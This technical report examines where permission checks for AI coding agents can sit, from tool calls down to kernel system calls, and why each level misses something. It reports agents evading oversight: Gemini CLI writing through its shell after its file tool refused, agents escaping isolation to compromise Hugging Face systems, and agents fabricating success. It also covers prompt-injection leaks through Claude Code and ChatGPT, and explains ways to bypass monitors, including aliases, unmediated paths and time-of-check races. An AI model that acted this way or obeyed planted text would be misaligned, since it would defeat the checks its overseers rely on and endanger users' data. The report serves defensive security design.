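# At what level to describe AI agent actions for permission checks

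## The path from a request to an effect, and where it can be checked

An AI agent consists of a language model that calls tools to pursue a task and the software that runs the model. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI edit files on a developer's machine, run commands and contact remote services. These actions can destroy or disclose data, so the people who deploy agents add permission checks. A permission check compares a description of an action with a set of rules, called a policy, and then allows or blocks the action.

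A request to an agent starts as a sentence, becomes a structured message from the model, then a series of instructions to the operating system, and sometimes a message to another company's server. A check can sit at any of these points, and its position determines what its rules can name, such as a person, a folder, a command or a network address. Where to put the check is an old question in computer security that the spread of agents has reopened.

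### Old logs and a message to Dana

Suppose a user types, "Delete the build logs older than 30 days and email Dana a summary." Build logs are text files that record each attempt to compile a program. The logs are in /srv/build/logs, and Dana is a colleague whose address is dana@example.com.

The model can do neither thing by itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, a model only produces a structured request, with the name of a tool and its arguments. A program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, after which the model makes another request or finishes. The structured request is a *tool call*, and the program around the model is the *harness*. This task takes two tool calls:

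```
shell(command = "find /srv/build/logs -type f -mtime +30 -delete")
send_email(to = "dana@example.com", body = "Deleted 212 build logs ...")
```

"Harness" still has no single definition, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, though in most uses the model supplies the reasoning and the harness supplies the tools and constraints. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness. This includes permission checks, which vary widely. Mini-SWE-agent, at about 100 lines, has only limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex CLI combines written rules, a second model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox (a confined environment) on each of three operating systems.

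Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers without waiting for the customer's harness. The work is usually complete by the time the response arrives, so a check in the harness comes too late to prevent it.

In the shell command, find searches the folder, "-mtime +30" selects files by age, and "-delete" removes them. The program drops fractions of a day, according to the manual text that cliffordw (2015) quoted on a Linux forum, so "+30" matches only files at least 31 days old. A log aged 30 days and six hours survives. The difference is harmless, but the command no longer follows the user's rule exactly. GNU's *Deleting Files* lists several other ways to write the command, for instance by passing the file names to the separate program rm. It also warns that with some of these forms, a person who can rename folders during the search can redirect the deletion to a file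 somewhere else, so even the full text of a command does not determine its effect.

To run the command, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts find, and find asks the kernel (the core of the operating system) to do the work. A request of this kind is a *system call*, which the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. On the deletion side, find reads directories and then, as GNU notes, issues a separate system call for every file it deletes. The tool strace records such calls, and the Linux manual page *strace(1)* gives the notation: the call's name, its arguments in parentheses, its return value. An invented and much abridged trace of the task, with plain words in square brackets, might run:

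```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "/srv/build/logs", O_RDONLY|O_DIRECTORY) = 4
getdents64(4, [names of the files in the folder]) = 8184
unlinkat(4, "build-0917.log", 0) = 0
unlinkat(4, "build-0918.log", 0) = 0
...
connect(9, [203.0.113.25, port 443]) = 0
write(9, [1460 encrypted bytes]) = 1460
```

The call unlinkat takes a number that stands for an open folder, a path and some flags, and deletes that name from the file system, as Arch Linux's *unlink(2)* describes. Its arguments don't include what the file contained or why anyone wanted it deleted. The last two lines are for the email. By then the mail software has encrypted the message, so the kernel receives only a network address and unreadable bytes. The recipient and the text become readable again at the mail service, which decrypts the bytes into a request to send this body to dana@example.com from the user's account.

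The path ends with the *effect*, a change or disclosure in the world. Here, the logs are gone and a summary is in Dana's inbox.

Suppose the task goes wrong in two ways. First, the folder also holds audit records that the company must keep, in files such as audit-2026-08.log, and the command deletes them along with everything else. Second, the user's address book contains another Dana, outside the company, at dana@example.net, and the model picks that address. No component malfunctions in either case. The information that would expose each mistake is available at only some points on the path.

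| Point on the path | Audit records in the folder | The other Dana |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentence | "Build logs", with no hint that the folder holds anything else | "Dana", without an address |
| Tool call | Folder and age, no file names | Full address |
| System calls | Each file's name, one call at a time | The mail service's network address and encrypted bytes |
| Message to the mail service | Nothing, since the deletion is local | Full address and the sender's account |

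Both mistakes are also hard to undo. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) observes that no existing operating-system abstraction separates reversible operations from irreversible ones or requires higher authorization for the irreversible ones. For example, the kernel uses the same call to delete a stray log and the only copy of an audit record.

### Why an agent does the wrong thing

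The wrong address could have got into that tool call for different reasons. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several American universities and other organisations, lists external manipulation, model errors and misaligned objectives, and argues that the same security requirements apply to all three.

The manipulation that matters most for agents is *prompt injection*, which is text in material the agent reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives the user's request, a web page and the contents of a file as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which parts are orders. For example, an outsider might plant an instruction in one of the build logs for the reader to send the summary to example.net. The position paper describes a real attack on ChatGPT's app for Mac computers,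 in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker's server, inside the web addresses of invisible images. In another case, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and leak them through network name lookups, using a command that Anthropic had exempted from human approval.

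A model can make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. For example, it might choose the wrong person when two people share a first name, or treat a folder called "logs" as if it could only contain logs.

A model with misaligned aims pursues something other than what its user or developer intended. Steinder and Franke cite evidence that capable agents under pressure can fabricate success, suppress signs of failure or act covertly to avoid abandoning a task. Such an agent might delete a log because it records the agent's own mistake. The position paper also cites an incident in which agents, without direction from an outside attacker, got around their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were running in OpenAI's internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off.

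A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions would miss an honest mix-up between two Danas, but a check on the action itself covers every cause, because dana@example.net lies outside the company however it got into the tool call. The position paper therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and assumes nothing about its behaviour. It explicitly leaves aside the broader problems of making models honest or accurate.

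### The reference monitor

The usual standard for such a check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and the study describes how to defend those computers against a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who can write and run arbitrary programs. An agent poses a fairly similar problem, because it is a program that runs with a user's authority and whose next step nobody can predict.

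Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted kinds of access (read, write, execute) in the cells. In the study's second volume, Anderson stresses that the operating system itself must stay within a user's permissions whenever it acts for that user.

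A mechanism that implements this idea has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper proof, since anyone who can alter it can also disable it.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works.

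Anderson used GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, as an example of how a reference monitor can fail. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, which is a simple reference monitor. But for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke the check. If the operating system is treated as the monitor instead, the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to verify, and people had already broken into it in several exercises.

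Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, applied Anderson's requirements to a range of defences and found that a written instruction to the model, such as "never delete audit records", meets none of the requirements. The model may ignore the instruction, and injected text can override it because both reach the model through the same input. Nobody can verify the instruction's effect in advance, because the effect depends on a neural network. Checks outside the model, such as a sandbox or a harness that intercepts tool calls, can do better, but only for the routes they cover.

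Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called that last condition *complete mediation*. It is one of their eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and it requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. The same concern applies to agents that treat a permission the user granted once as good for later actions.

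Li and colleagues tested how well three coding agents follow the principle. With a script in place of the model and approvals switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project folder, but a shell command reached the forbidden location under all three agents. With a real model, Gemini CLI wrote the file through its shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Five runs are too few to show how often this happens in general, but the scripted test shows that the check covered only the file tool. Similarly, a shell command could delete the audit logs even if the harness guarded its "delete file" tool perfectly.

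According to the position paper, a reference monitor can provide complete mediation through several enforcement points, such as one in the harness and one on the network, as long as together they cover every action that matters and the agent cannot get around them.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *least privilege*, is that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job needs. They justify it chiefly by the damage that accidents and errors can do, so it complements Anderson's concern with malice. The log task needs only the power to delete certain files in one folder and to write to one person. By default, a coding agent has far more power than that, because whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent.

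### The semantic gap

To grant an agent only those two powers, somebody has to write them down in terms that a check can apply. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a user who must translate protection needs into "a radically different specification language" will make errors. For agents, researchers now study this translation problem as the *semantic gap*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term for the mismatch between the level of abstraction at which people write a policy and the level at which a system can enforce it. The company's rule is about audit records and colleagues, but the system can enforce only rules about paths, commands, addresses and bytes.

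Ordinary software has the same gap but manages it with fixed layers. The kernel decides which programs may write to which folders. A browser, one layer up, decides which cookies go to which websites, which the kernel could not do because cookies and websites are not defined at its level. A policy can only express distinctions that its vocabulary contains, so each decision falls to the layer that has the right terms for it. The position paper argues that agents lack these layers and turn a very general instruction straight into low-level actions. Agents also combine tools as they go and visit arbitrary web addresses, so nobody can list their possible actions in advance, as one can list a kernel's system calls.

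This complaint slightly overstates the problem in the log task. The send_email tool is something like a proper layer, with a named recipient that a rule can compare with the company's directory. The complaint fits the shell tool better, because its single argument can hold any program. *ActPlane* (2026), which proposes enforcing agent policies in the operating system, gives the example of a git commit (a command that records changes to a code base) inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. A check on tool calls receives only the request to run the script.

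Moving the check down to the kernel catches the commit but loses information about the task. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes system calls such as open, read and connect as neutral in isolation, with meaning that comes from the task around them. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that a sandbox is hard to bypass but has no access to an action's purpose, while a check on the model's requests can take purpose into account but cannot determine what a tool will do once it is running.

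## How the choice of description limits a policy

As the log task showed, every description of an action leaves something out. Simple mathematics shows how these omissions limit a policy, however well people write its rules.

An *execution* is everything that happens when an agent's action runs. A level, such as tool calls or system calls, is a function d that turns each execution x into a description d(x). A policy is a function P that turns each description into "allow" or "deny". The verdict on x is P(d(x)), so two executions with the same description always get the same verdict. If a harmless execution x and a harmful execution y have the same description, every policy at that level either denies x or allows y.

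In *Beyond Proof of Possession*, Gallo (2026) applies this argument to agents that prove their authority with a key or token. An agent may present the same key and token in two requests to write data, but only one request may continue the task that a user authorised. A policy that decides from the key and token alone must treat both requests alike. To distinguish them, it needs a finer description that includes the history behind each request.

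### The least possible cost

Suppose a harness describes an action only as "python cleanup.py", and the agent runs this command 100 times. In 97 runs the script clears old build logs, and in the other 3 it deletes audit records. Suppose also that one harmful run hurts the company as much as 50 needless refusals. The numbers are invented, but the resulting choice is typical. Allowing the command lets through 3 harmful runs, which hurt the company as much as 150 needless refusals. Refusing it blocks 97 harmless runs. No policy that uses only this description can do better than refusing every time, because the description is the same for all 100 runs.

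In general, let g(v) be the number of good executions with description v and b(v) the number of bad ones. Let r be the cost of a refusal and m the cost of a miss, meaning a bad execution that the policy allows. Denying v costs g(v) × r and allowing it costs b(v) × m. The best policy takes the smaller of the two for each description:

```
least cost = sum over all descriptions v of  min( g(v) × r ,  b(v) × m )
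```

Choosing at random doesn't help, because the average of two losses is never below the smaller one. A more capable judge doesn't help either if it gets the same description. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a closely related result. For any given information and tolerated rate of misses, there is a minimum rate of false refusals that no rule or combination of rules using that information can go below.

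Splitting a description into finer ones never raises the least cost. Whichever verdict was cheaper for the whole, the policy can still give it to every part, for the same total. The cost falls only if the parts call for different verdicts, so some splits are worth a lot and others nothing:

| Description | Harmless runs | Harmful runs | Cost of allowing | Cost of refusing | Least cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
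| python cleanup.py | 97 | 3 | 150 | 97 | 97 |
| ... touching the build logs only | 97 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| ... touching the audit folder | 0 | 3 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| ... started before noon | 49 | 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| ... started after noon | 48 | 2 | 100 | 48 | 48 |

Adding the directory to the description brings the total to zero, while adding the time of day leaves it at 97. Real cases tend to fall in between. If ten of the harmless runs also touch the audit folder, perhaps to read a file there, the best policy refuses those ten along with the three harmful runs, and the total rises to 10. Adding the kind of access, read or delete, would bring the total back to zero.

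Moving a check to another level usually isn't a split, though. System calls distinguish audit records from build logs but not the two Danas from each other, and the tool call does the reverse. Neither description refines the other, so the mathematics doesn't show which is better. Gallo likewise finds only a partial order when comparing authorisation mechanisms by what they can distinguish. Combining both descriptions does refine each of them, so the best policy using both does at least as well as the best policy using either alone.

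Ray tested one such addition, the source of the instruction behind an action. Ray took the final tool call from 123 task plans in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and made two versions of each. The action and instruction were byte-for-byte identical in both, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that receives only the action can do no better than chance. When the judges also received the source, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50% for a half-billion-parameter one. Finer information lowers the minimum achievable loss, but a weak judge may benefit little from it.

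The bound also assumes a fixed set of executions, but an agent may try something else after a refusal. Ray reran a small agent through 949 episodes with and without a judge that could block its tool calls. The stricter of two judges cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's success rate on its proper tasks fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, five attacks succeeded only when that judge was present. Past counts are even less reliable when there is an attacker, who can choose harmful actions whose descriptions are allowed.

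### Three ways a check fails

*Indistinguishable acts* are two acts, one acceptable and one not, that have the same description at the level of the check. In a real case, secret keys leaked from Claude Code through a command that was exempt from the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies the command as ping, which people normally use to test a network connection. The exemption named only the program, so it covered both a harmless ping and one that carries a secret key inside the name it looks up, and only a more detailed description can distinguish the two.

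An *alias* is one of several descriptions under which the same effect can occur. A rule against the program rm doesn't stop find with its "-delete" option, or a Python script, from removing the same files. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) raised this problem for a rule against sending messages, because there may be many ways to send one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the definition of "send" has to include them all. The best policy at the level would cover every alias, so forgetting one adds to the cost beyond the bound. More detail tends to make this worse. It helps to use a description that gives all the variants one name, as the kernel does by handling file deletions from both rm and find as "unlink".

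An *unmediated path* is a way for an agent to cause an effect without passing the permission check, like the shell in Li and colleagues' test of Gemini CLI. Rewording the file tool's rules would not have helped, because those rules didn't apply to shell commands. The remedy is to close the path or add a check to it.

An unmediated path can also begin inside an approved action. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) distinguishes the effects that a monitor has verified in a request, Req(a), from the effects that action a actually produces in state S, Eff(S, a). The monitor's view is sufficient only if the action has no effects beyond those verified, or Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a). A tool whose code has changed since its approval can break this condition even though its calls look the same.

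### The price of detail

Schneider called the abstractions of an operating system a "coarse basis" for least privilege, because they often force people to write rules that only approximate the policy they want. Finer descriptions allow more precise rules, but somebody has to write and maintain those rules. Each additional yes-or-no detail can double the number of descriptions, so ten details give up to 1,024. A wildcard lets one rule cover many descriptions, but it may cover more than the rule's author realised.

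*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of a client who allows a security-testing agent to send only GET and HEAD web requests, which normally just retrieve information. If the monitor describes network activity as whole web requests, the rule is one line. If it describes the lower-level steps separately (looking up the server's name, opening a connection, setting up encryption), the policy needs extra rules to allow each of them. A monitor in the kernel could not apply the original rule, because encryption hides the type of request.

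Long policies are also hard to check. Schneider recommends a collection of simple policies that must all agree, because people struggle to understand a single large one. Software can't always check a policy either. Ray shows that if a policy language has two counters that can go up and down, no program can decide in every case whether a set of rules would ever block anything. A more limited language avoids this problem and can still express spending caps and revoked permissions. According to the position paper on agent security, complexity leads administrators to write policies that are too permissive and users to approve prompts they have misread.

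A description could include every detail of an execution, down to the microsecond at which the command started. Each execution would then have its own description, so the best possible policy would make no errors. But no description would ever occur twice, so nobody could write the rules in advance. The useful details are those that separate good executions from bad ones and that a rule's author can anticipate.

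### Reading a program before it runs

In the cleanup example, naming the directory removed the whole cost. The text "python cleanup.py" doesn't contain the directory, but a check could open the script and try to work out which folders it will touch. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) distinguish two reasons why enforcement can fail. The mechanism may be unable to observe the events that matter, or it may have the information but lack the computing power to draw the conclusion. The cost bound concerns the first reason. A check that reads scripts faces the second, because it may have the full script and still be unable to compute which folders the script will touch.

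Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, holds that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a script will delete an audit record. For any program A that deletes nothing, someone could write a script that runs A and then deletes an audit record. The script deletes the record exactly when A finishes, so the checker could also determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every A.

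The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but not one that is right about many and refuses the rest. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a check that is meant to admit only programs that eventually stop, and accepts those that stop within 100 steps. It never admits a program that runs forever, but it rejects slower programs that also stop. For an agent's scripts, the equivalent is to approve only simple ones that state their file names explicitly. If a script gets a folder's name from a web page when it runs, even a perfect check of its text beforehand can't determine which folder it will use.

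A monitor that watches the program run doesn't have to predict what the program will do. It can refuse the specific step that would delete an audit record. But by then `find` may have already deleted 200 logs, and somebody has to deal with a half-finished job.

### Watching a single run

This kind of monitor observes the steps of one run and can stop the run before a step that would break the policy. It has no information about the future or about other runs that might have happened. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies of the form "this bad thing never happens". Every violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it.

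"Never delete an audit record" is a safety property, but "After deleting the logs, eventually email Dana" is not, because the agent could always still send the email later. A monitor that can only refuse steps also can't make the agent send it. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider used a similar example to show that such monitors can't enforce every safety property.

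A safety property can depend on the past. Schneider's best-known example forbids sending any message after reading a file, so the monitor has to remember only whether a file has been read. History is therefore one more detail that a description can contain. Including it splits "send" into two descriptions, and the monitor allows a send only if no read came before it. Some monitors for coding agents, such as *Tether* (2026), apply rules of this kind to actions that they infer from system calls.

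*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that history matters in practice. In 22 of 60 runs, the test agent went beyond what the user had consented to by combining steps that were each permitted. A guard that compared actions with the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that took the combination into account eliminated the violations.

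### Policies about many runs

Some policies apply to a set of runs, and no single run can violate them. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) gave these policies that name and developed a theory of them. One example is a limit on the average response time over all runs, which may allow a slow run if the others are fast. Another forbids a system that splits a secret into several shares from outputting all of them across its runs. The most important for security is *noninterference*, which requires that the actions of confidential users not affect what other users can observe. Compliance depends on what the system would have done in a different run.

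Pandey and colleagues apply this to an assistant that arranges meetings. It is allowed to share which hours are free but nothing about why the others are busy. Suppose two runs differ only in one busy hour, which is for an ordinary meeting in the first run and a confidential job interview in the second. The assistant offers Tuesday in the first run and Thursday in the second. Both offers are for free hours and neither mentions the interview, but the choice of day depends on whether there is one.

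A monitor that looks at one run and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of this kind, because each run is compliant by itself and any alarm about it would be false. The cost formula doesn't apply, because it needs a count of good and bad executions and here no execution is bad on its own. Adding history from the same run doesn't change this. The monitor could forbid all messages once the assistant has read the reasons, but that would also block honest offers.

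In the secret-sharing example, a log that persists between runs would be enough, since the monitor could count the shares already released and withhold the last one. The calendar example requires comparing the run with another that may never have taken place. Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models the actions from a pair of runs like these, one at a time, and the models approved almost all of them, but they flagged the problem when they received both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems they surveyed compares runs in this way. Even a system that did would get only statistical evidence, because a language model's choices can vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the secret.

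## Checks on system calls

A program can compute in its own memory without help, but it must make a system call to have the kernel delete a file, open a connection or start another program. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) observes that system calls are the only way to make persistent changes to a computer, which makes them a natural place to enforce restrictions. A program can't reach the kernel's memory, but a hostile one could overwrite a check placed in the libraries through which most programs make their system calls. *System call interposition* (2025), a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that nothing separates a library's memory from that of the program using it.

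### How Janus handles a call

Janus began in 1996 as a sandbox for programs such as document viewers. Web browsers of the time would start a viewer to display a PostScript file, which could contain instructions to read or write other files. The later version that Garfinkel described in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) consists of a small kernel module, mod_janus, which intercepts system calls, and an ordinary program, janus, which applies the policy.

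At the start, janus reads a file that lists the files and network resources the application may use. It then creates a new process, which gives up everything it has open, and attaches to that process through the kernel module. The new process starts the application. When the application calls open("foo"), the following happens:

1. The processor switches from the application to the kernel.
2. A hook at the kernel's entry point diverts the call to mod_janus, because open is on a list of sensitive calls.
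3. mod_janus puts the application to sleep and notifies janus.
4. janus fetches the details of the call, including the file name, compares them with the policy and returns a verdict.
5. If the verdict is "allow", the kernel carries out the call as usual. If it is "deny", the application receives an error and the file stays closed.

Once an application has opened a file, it refers to the file by a number, its *file descriptor*. Janus checks access when the application first obtains a descriptor, so later reads and writes can run at full speed. The same policy applies to any process the application starts.

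Checking every system call in a separate program is slow. Provos built a similar system, Systrace, and timed a trivial call on a 1.14 GHz processor. The call took 0.35 microseconds without monitoring, 0.46 when the check ran entirely in the kernel, and 37.71 when the check needed the separate program. Systrace therefore keeps a small table in the kernel for calls that the policy always allows or always denies.

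### What coding agents use today

Linux and macOS now have sandboxing mechanisms of their own, and coding agents combine several of them:

- *Seccomp* runs a small filter program in the kernel at the start of each system call. The filter decides from the call's number and the raw values of its arguments.
- *Linux security modules* add checks deeper in the kernel, at the points where it is about to use a file, socket or process. AppArmor and SELinux are modules that an administrator configures. *Landlock* is a module that lets an ordinary program restrict itself and its children, with rules that grant rights over a folder and everything under it. Newer versions can also restrict TCP ports.
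- *Namespaces* give a process its own view of the system, for example with only some of the folders or without a network connection. The tool *bubblewrap* sets up such a view and starts a program inside it.
- *Seatbelt* is the sandbox built into macOS. Its checks, like those of the Linux modules, run deep in the kernel.

Claude Code can sandbox commands using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to Anthropic's documentation, but the user has to turn the sandbox on. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. It can read almost every file on the computer, including those with passwords and keys, unless someone excludes them. The sandbox also blocks writes to Claude Code's own settings, because a command that could edit them could grant itself more permissions. This partly meets Anderson's requirement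 that a monitor be tamper proof.

A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a network namespace without an outside connection, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks all network connections except those to a proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested hostname against lists of allowed and forbidden domains. Tools that ignore the proxy settings, such as most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data.

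According to OpenAI, Codex turns on its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that network access is off by default. On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt. On Linux, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found Landlock rules for files and a seccomp filter to block the network. OpenAI's current instructions ask Linux users to install bubblewrap, and *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Landlock as the fallback. Vaughan also lists three network modes: an empty network namespace, a seccomp filter that blocks the calls connect, bind and sendto so that traffic has to use a proxy, and unrestricted access.

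### The log task at this level

Suppose the company from the log task wrote its policy in the language of Systrace, with a default of refusing whatever no rule permits. Two of the rules might be:

```
fswrite: filename match "/srv/build/logs/build-*" then permit
connect: sockaddr eq "inet-[203.0.113.25]:443" then permit
```

In Systrace, "fswrite" stands for every system call that changes the file system, so the first rule applies whichever program deletes the files. The rule also protects audit-2026-08.log, although neither the user's messages nor the model's output mentioned audit records.

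Landlock can't express this rule. It grants the right to delete files by folder, so a process allowed to delete build logs can also delete audit records in the same folder. The company would have to move the audit records to a separate folder. Claude Code's settings can exclude a single path inside a writable folder, but someone has to know the file is there and list it.

The table shows what the kernel has to work with for each fact that matters in the task.

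| Fact | What the kernel has | Can a rule use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which file the command deletes | The path and the file itself | Yes, in most mechanisms |
| Which process asks | The process, its user and its parent | Yes |
| Which server it contacts | Network address and port | Yes, in most mechanisms |
| Whether the log is over 30 days old | The file's modification time | Not in Landlock or seccomp |
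| Who receives the email | Encrypted bytes | No |
| What the mail service does next | Nothing | No |
| Why the agent deletes the file | Nothing | No |

The age limit is part of the command's purpose, but it doesn't appear in the system calls because the program find applies it before making any call to delete a file. If the model wrote "+3" instead of "+30", find would delete four weeks of recent logs, and each deletion would satisfy the rule about build logs.

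The rule about connections permits the message to either Dana, since both messages would go to the same mail service. Claude Code's proxy adds the service's host name to the description, but by default it does not decrypt the traffic, so the recipient remains hidden. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. The proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies, so a hostile program may also be able to reach a host other than the one it names. An experimental setting decrypts traffic at the proxy to insert credentials, but it doesn't filter the contents.

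Checks on system calls also can't take a program's state into account. Provos gives the example of a login service that should gain extra privileges only after a user enters the right password. A policy can forbid administrator logins altogether, but it can't make a privilege depend on whether the password check succeeded.

### Five kinds of error in Janus

Even when a rule can name the right thing, the monitor has to work out what a call refers to. Which file "x" refers to depends on the process's current folder, and what descriptor 5 refers to depends on what the process has opened. Garfinkel sorted the mistakes the Janus developers made into five classes.

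**Copying the operating system incorrectly.** Suppose a web server may listen on port 80 with TCP but not with UDP, the other common transport protocol, though it may create UDP sockets for other purposes, such as looking up host names. To apply this policy, Janus recorded each socket's type when the program created it. But Janus did not account for calls such as dup2(6, 7), which makes descriptor 7 refer to whatever descriptor 6 refers to, so its record of the socket type for descriptor 7 could become wrong.

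| Call | Descriptor 7 in the kernel | Descriptor 7 in Janus's record |
|---|---|---|
| Create a UDP socket, number 6 | Unused | Unused |
| Create a TCP socket, number 7 | TCP | TCP |
| close(7) | Closed | TCP |
| dup2(6, 7) | UDP | TCP |
| bind(7, port 80) | UDP, now on port 80 | TCP, so Janus allows the call |

The developers made Janus query the kernel for the socket's type each time, instead of adding dup2 and every other call that duplicates a descriptor to the calls that update the record. Experienced Unix programmers had written the faulty version, and several other people had read the code, but the error was discovered only during a rewrite years later.

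Janus also had its own code for turning a path such as "../foo" into a full file name, and this code missed some special cases. Replacing it with a call to the kernel's existing function for this fixed the errors and shortened the policy program by several hundred lines.

A monitor that watches only the obvious file calls leaves indirect paths unchecked. When a program crashes, the kernel may write a copy of its memory to a file without any call to `open`. A process can also receive an already open file from another process, or cause a trusted helper outside the sandbox to act for it.

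**Race conditions.** Something the call depends on changes after Janus has approved it and before the kernel carries it out.

**Allowing the wrong subset of calls.** A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path, and changing one at the right moment could send an approved access to a forbidden file. The developers considered banning the creation of links to forbidden files, but suitable links might already exist. Banning the creation and renaming of all links didn't help either, because a program could rename the folder containing a link. They then considered refusing to open links at all, but the Linux option for this covered only the last part of a path, so it missed links in the middle. Garfinkel concluded that blocking calls alone would not solve the problem. According to MIT, Linux has since added openat2, a version of the open call that can refuse links anywhere in the path.

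**Side effects of refusing.** Some programs start with an administrator's privileges and give them up with the call setuid. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD services that didn't check whether setuid had succeeded. If a sandbox refused the call, these services would keep running with full privileges, so it is safer to allow the call or stop the program. When a command fails in the sandbox of Claude Code, a coding agent, the model may try to run it again outside the sandbox, subject to the session's permission rules, unless a setting disables such retries.

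### A pointer in place of a file name

The trace of the log task earlier in this report included a line for each deletion. A seccomp filter on a typical PC receives something much less readable for the same call (the memory address here is invented):

```
strace prints:      unlinkat(4, "build-0917.log", 0)
a filter receives:  call 263, arguments 4, 0x55d0c2a71b40, 0
```

A program passes the arguments of a system call in the processor's registers, each of which holds one number. The file name "build-0917.log" doesn't fit, so it stays in the program's memory and the register holds its address, or *pointer*. The tool strace can print the name because it reads the program's memory. A seccomp filter can't read that memory, and *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) lists this among seccomp's main limitations.

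If find then stores the name audit-2026-08.log at the same address and deletes that file, the filter receives the same four numbers, so it can't distinguish the two deletions. The connect call has the same problem, because the network address is also behind a pointer. A filter can block connect entirely, as Codex's does in proxy mode, but it can't permit connections to only one server.

Seccomp works well for rules that depend only on numbers. It can forbid whole system calls, or just one kind of socket, since the kind is given as a number. Such rules can remove a lot of what an intruder might use. Provos examined policies for about 250 applications at a company that provided Unix accounts, and found that they allowed an average of 71 different system calls, out of several hundred. Seccomp can also refer a call to another process that can read the program's memory, but this makes the call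 much slower, and the memory may change after the other process reads it.

### Changing an argument after the check

*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) examines that last problem. A *wrapper* is a check that runs just before and after a system call. When a call includes a file name, the wrapper copies the name from the program's memory and compares it with the policy. The kernel then makes its own copy. If another thread of the same program changes the name in memory between the two copies, the wrapper approves one file and the kernel opens another. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race. Arguments that are plain numbers are safe from this form of the race because the wrapper and the kernel use the same copy.

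Watson tested three systems, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG, and bypassed all of them. Of the 23 GSWTK wrappers for Unix, 16 had at least one vulnerability. Of the other seven, one only counted system calls by number, and another relied on the kernel's record of the user's privileges.

In GSWTK, the gap between the two copies often lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on the 3.2 GHz test machine. In Systrace, which consulted a separate program, it exceeded 100,000 cycles. The attacks succeeded every time on all three systems, so the shorter gap in GSWTK gave no protection. They also worked on single-processor machines, because the kernel sometimes lets another thread run while it fetches data from disk.

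Two of the cases involved policies that ran on Systrace. One, from a test version of Sudo, a tool for running commands with another user's rights, logged each command. After the attack, the log contained a different command from the one that had run. This matters for agents because people may rely on a log of system calls to find out what an agent did. The other, Sysjail, was supposed to confine programs to a particular network address, but a program could switch to a different address after Sysjail had approved the permitted one.

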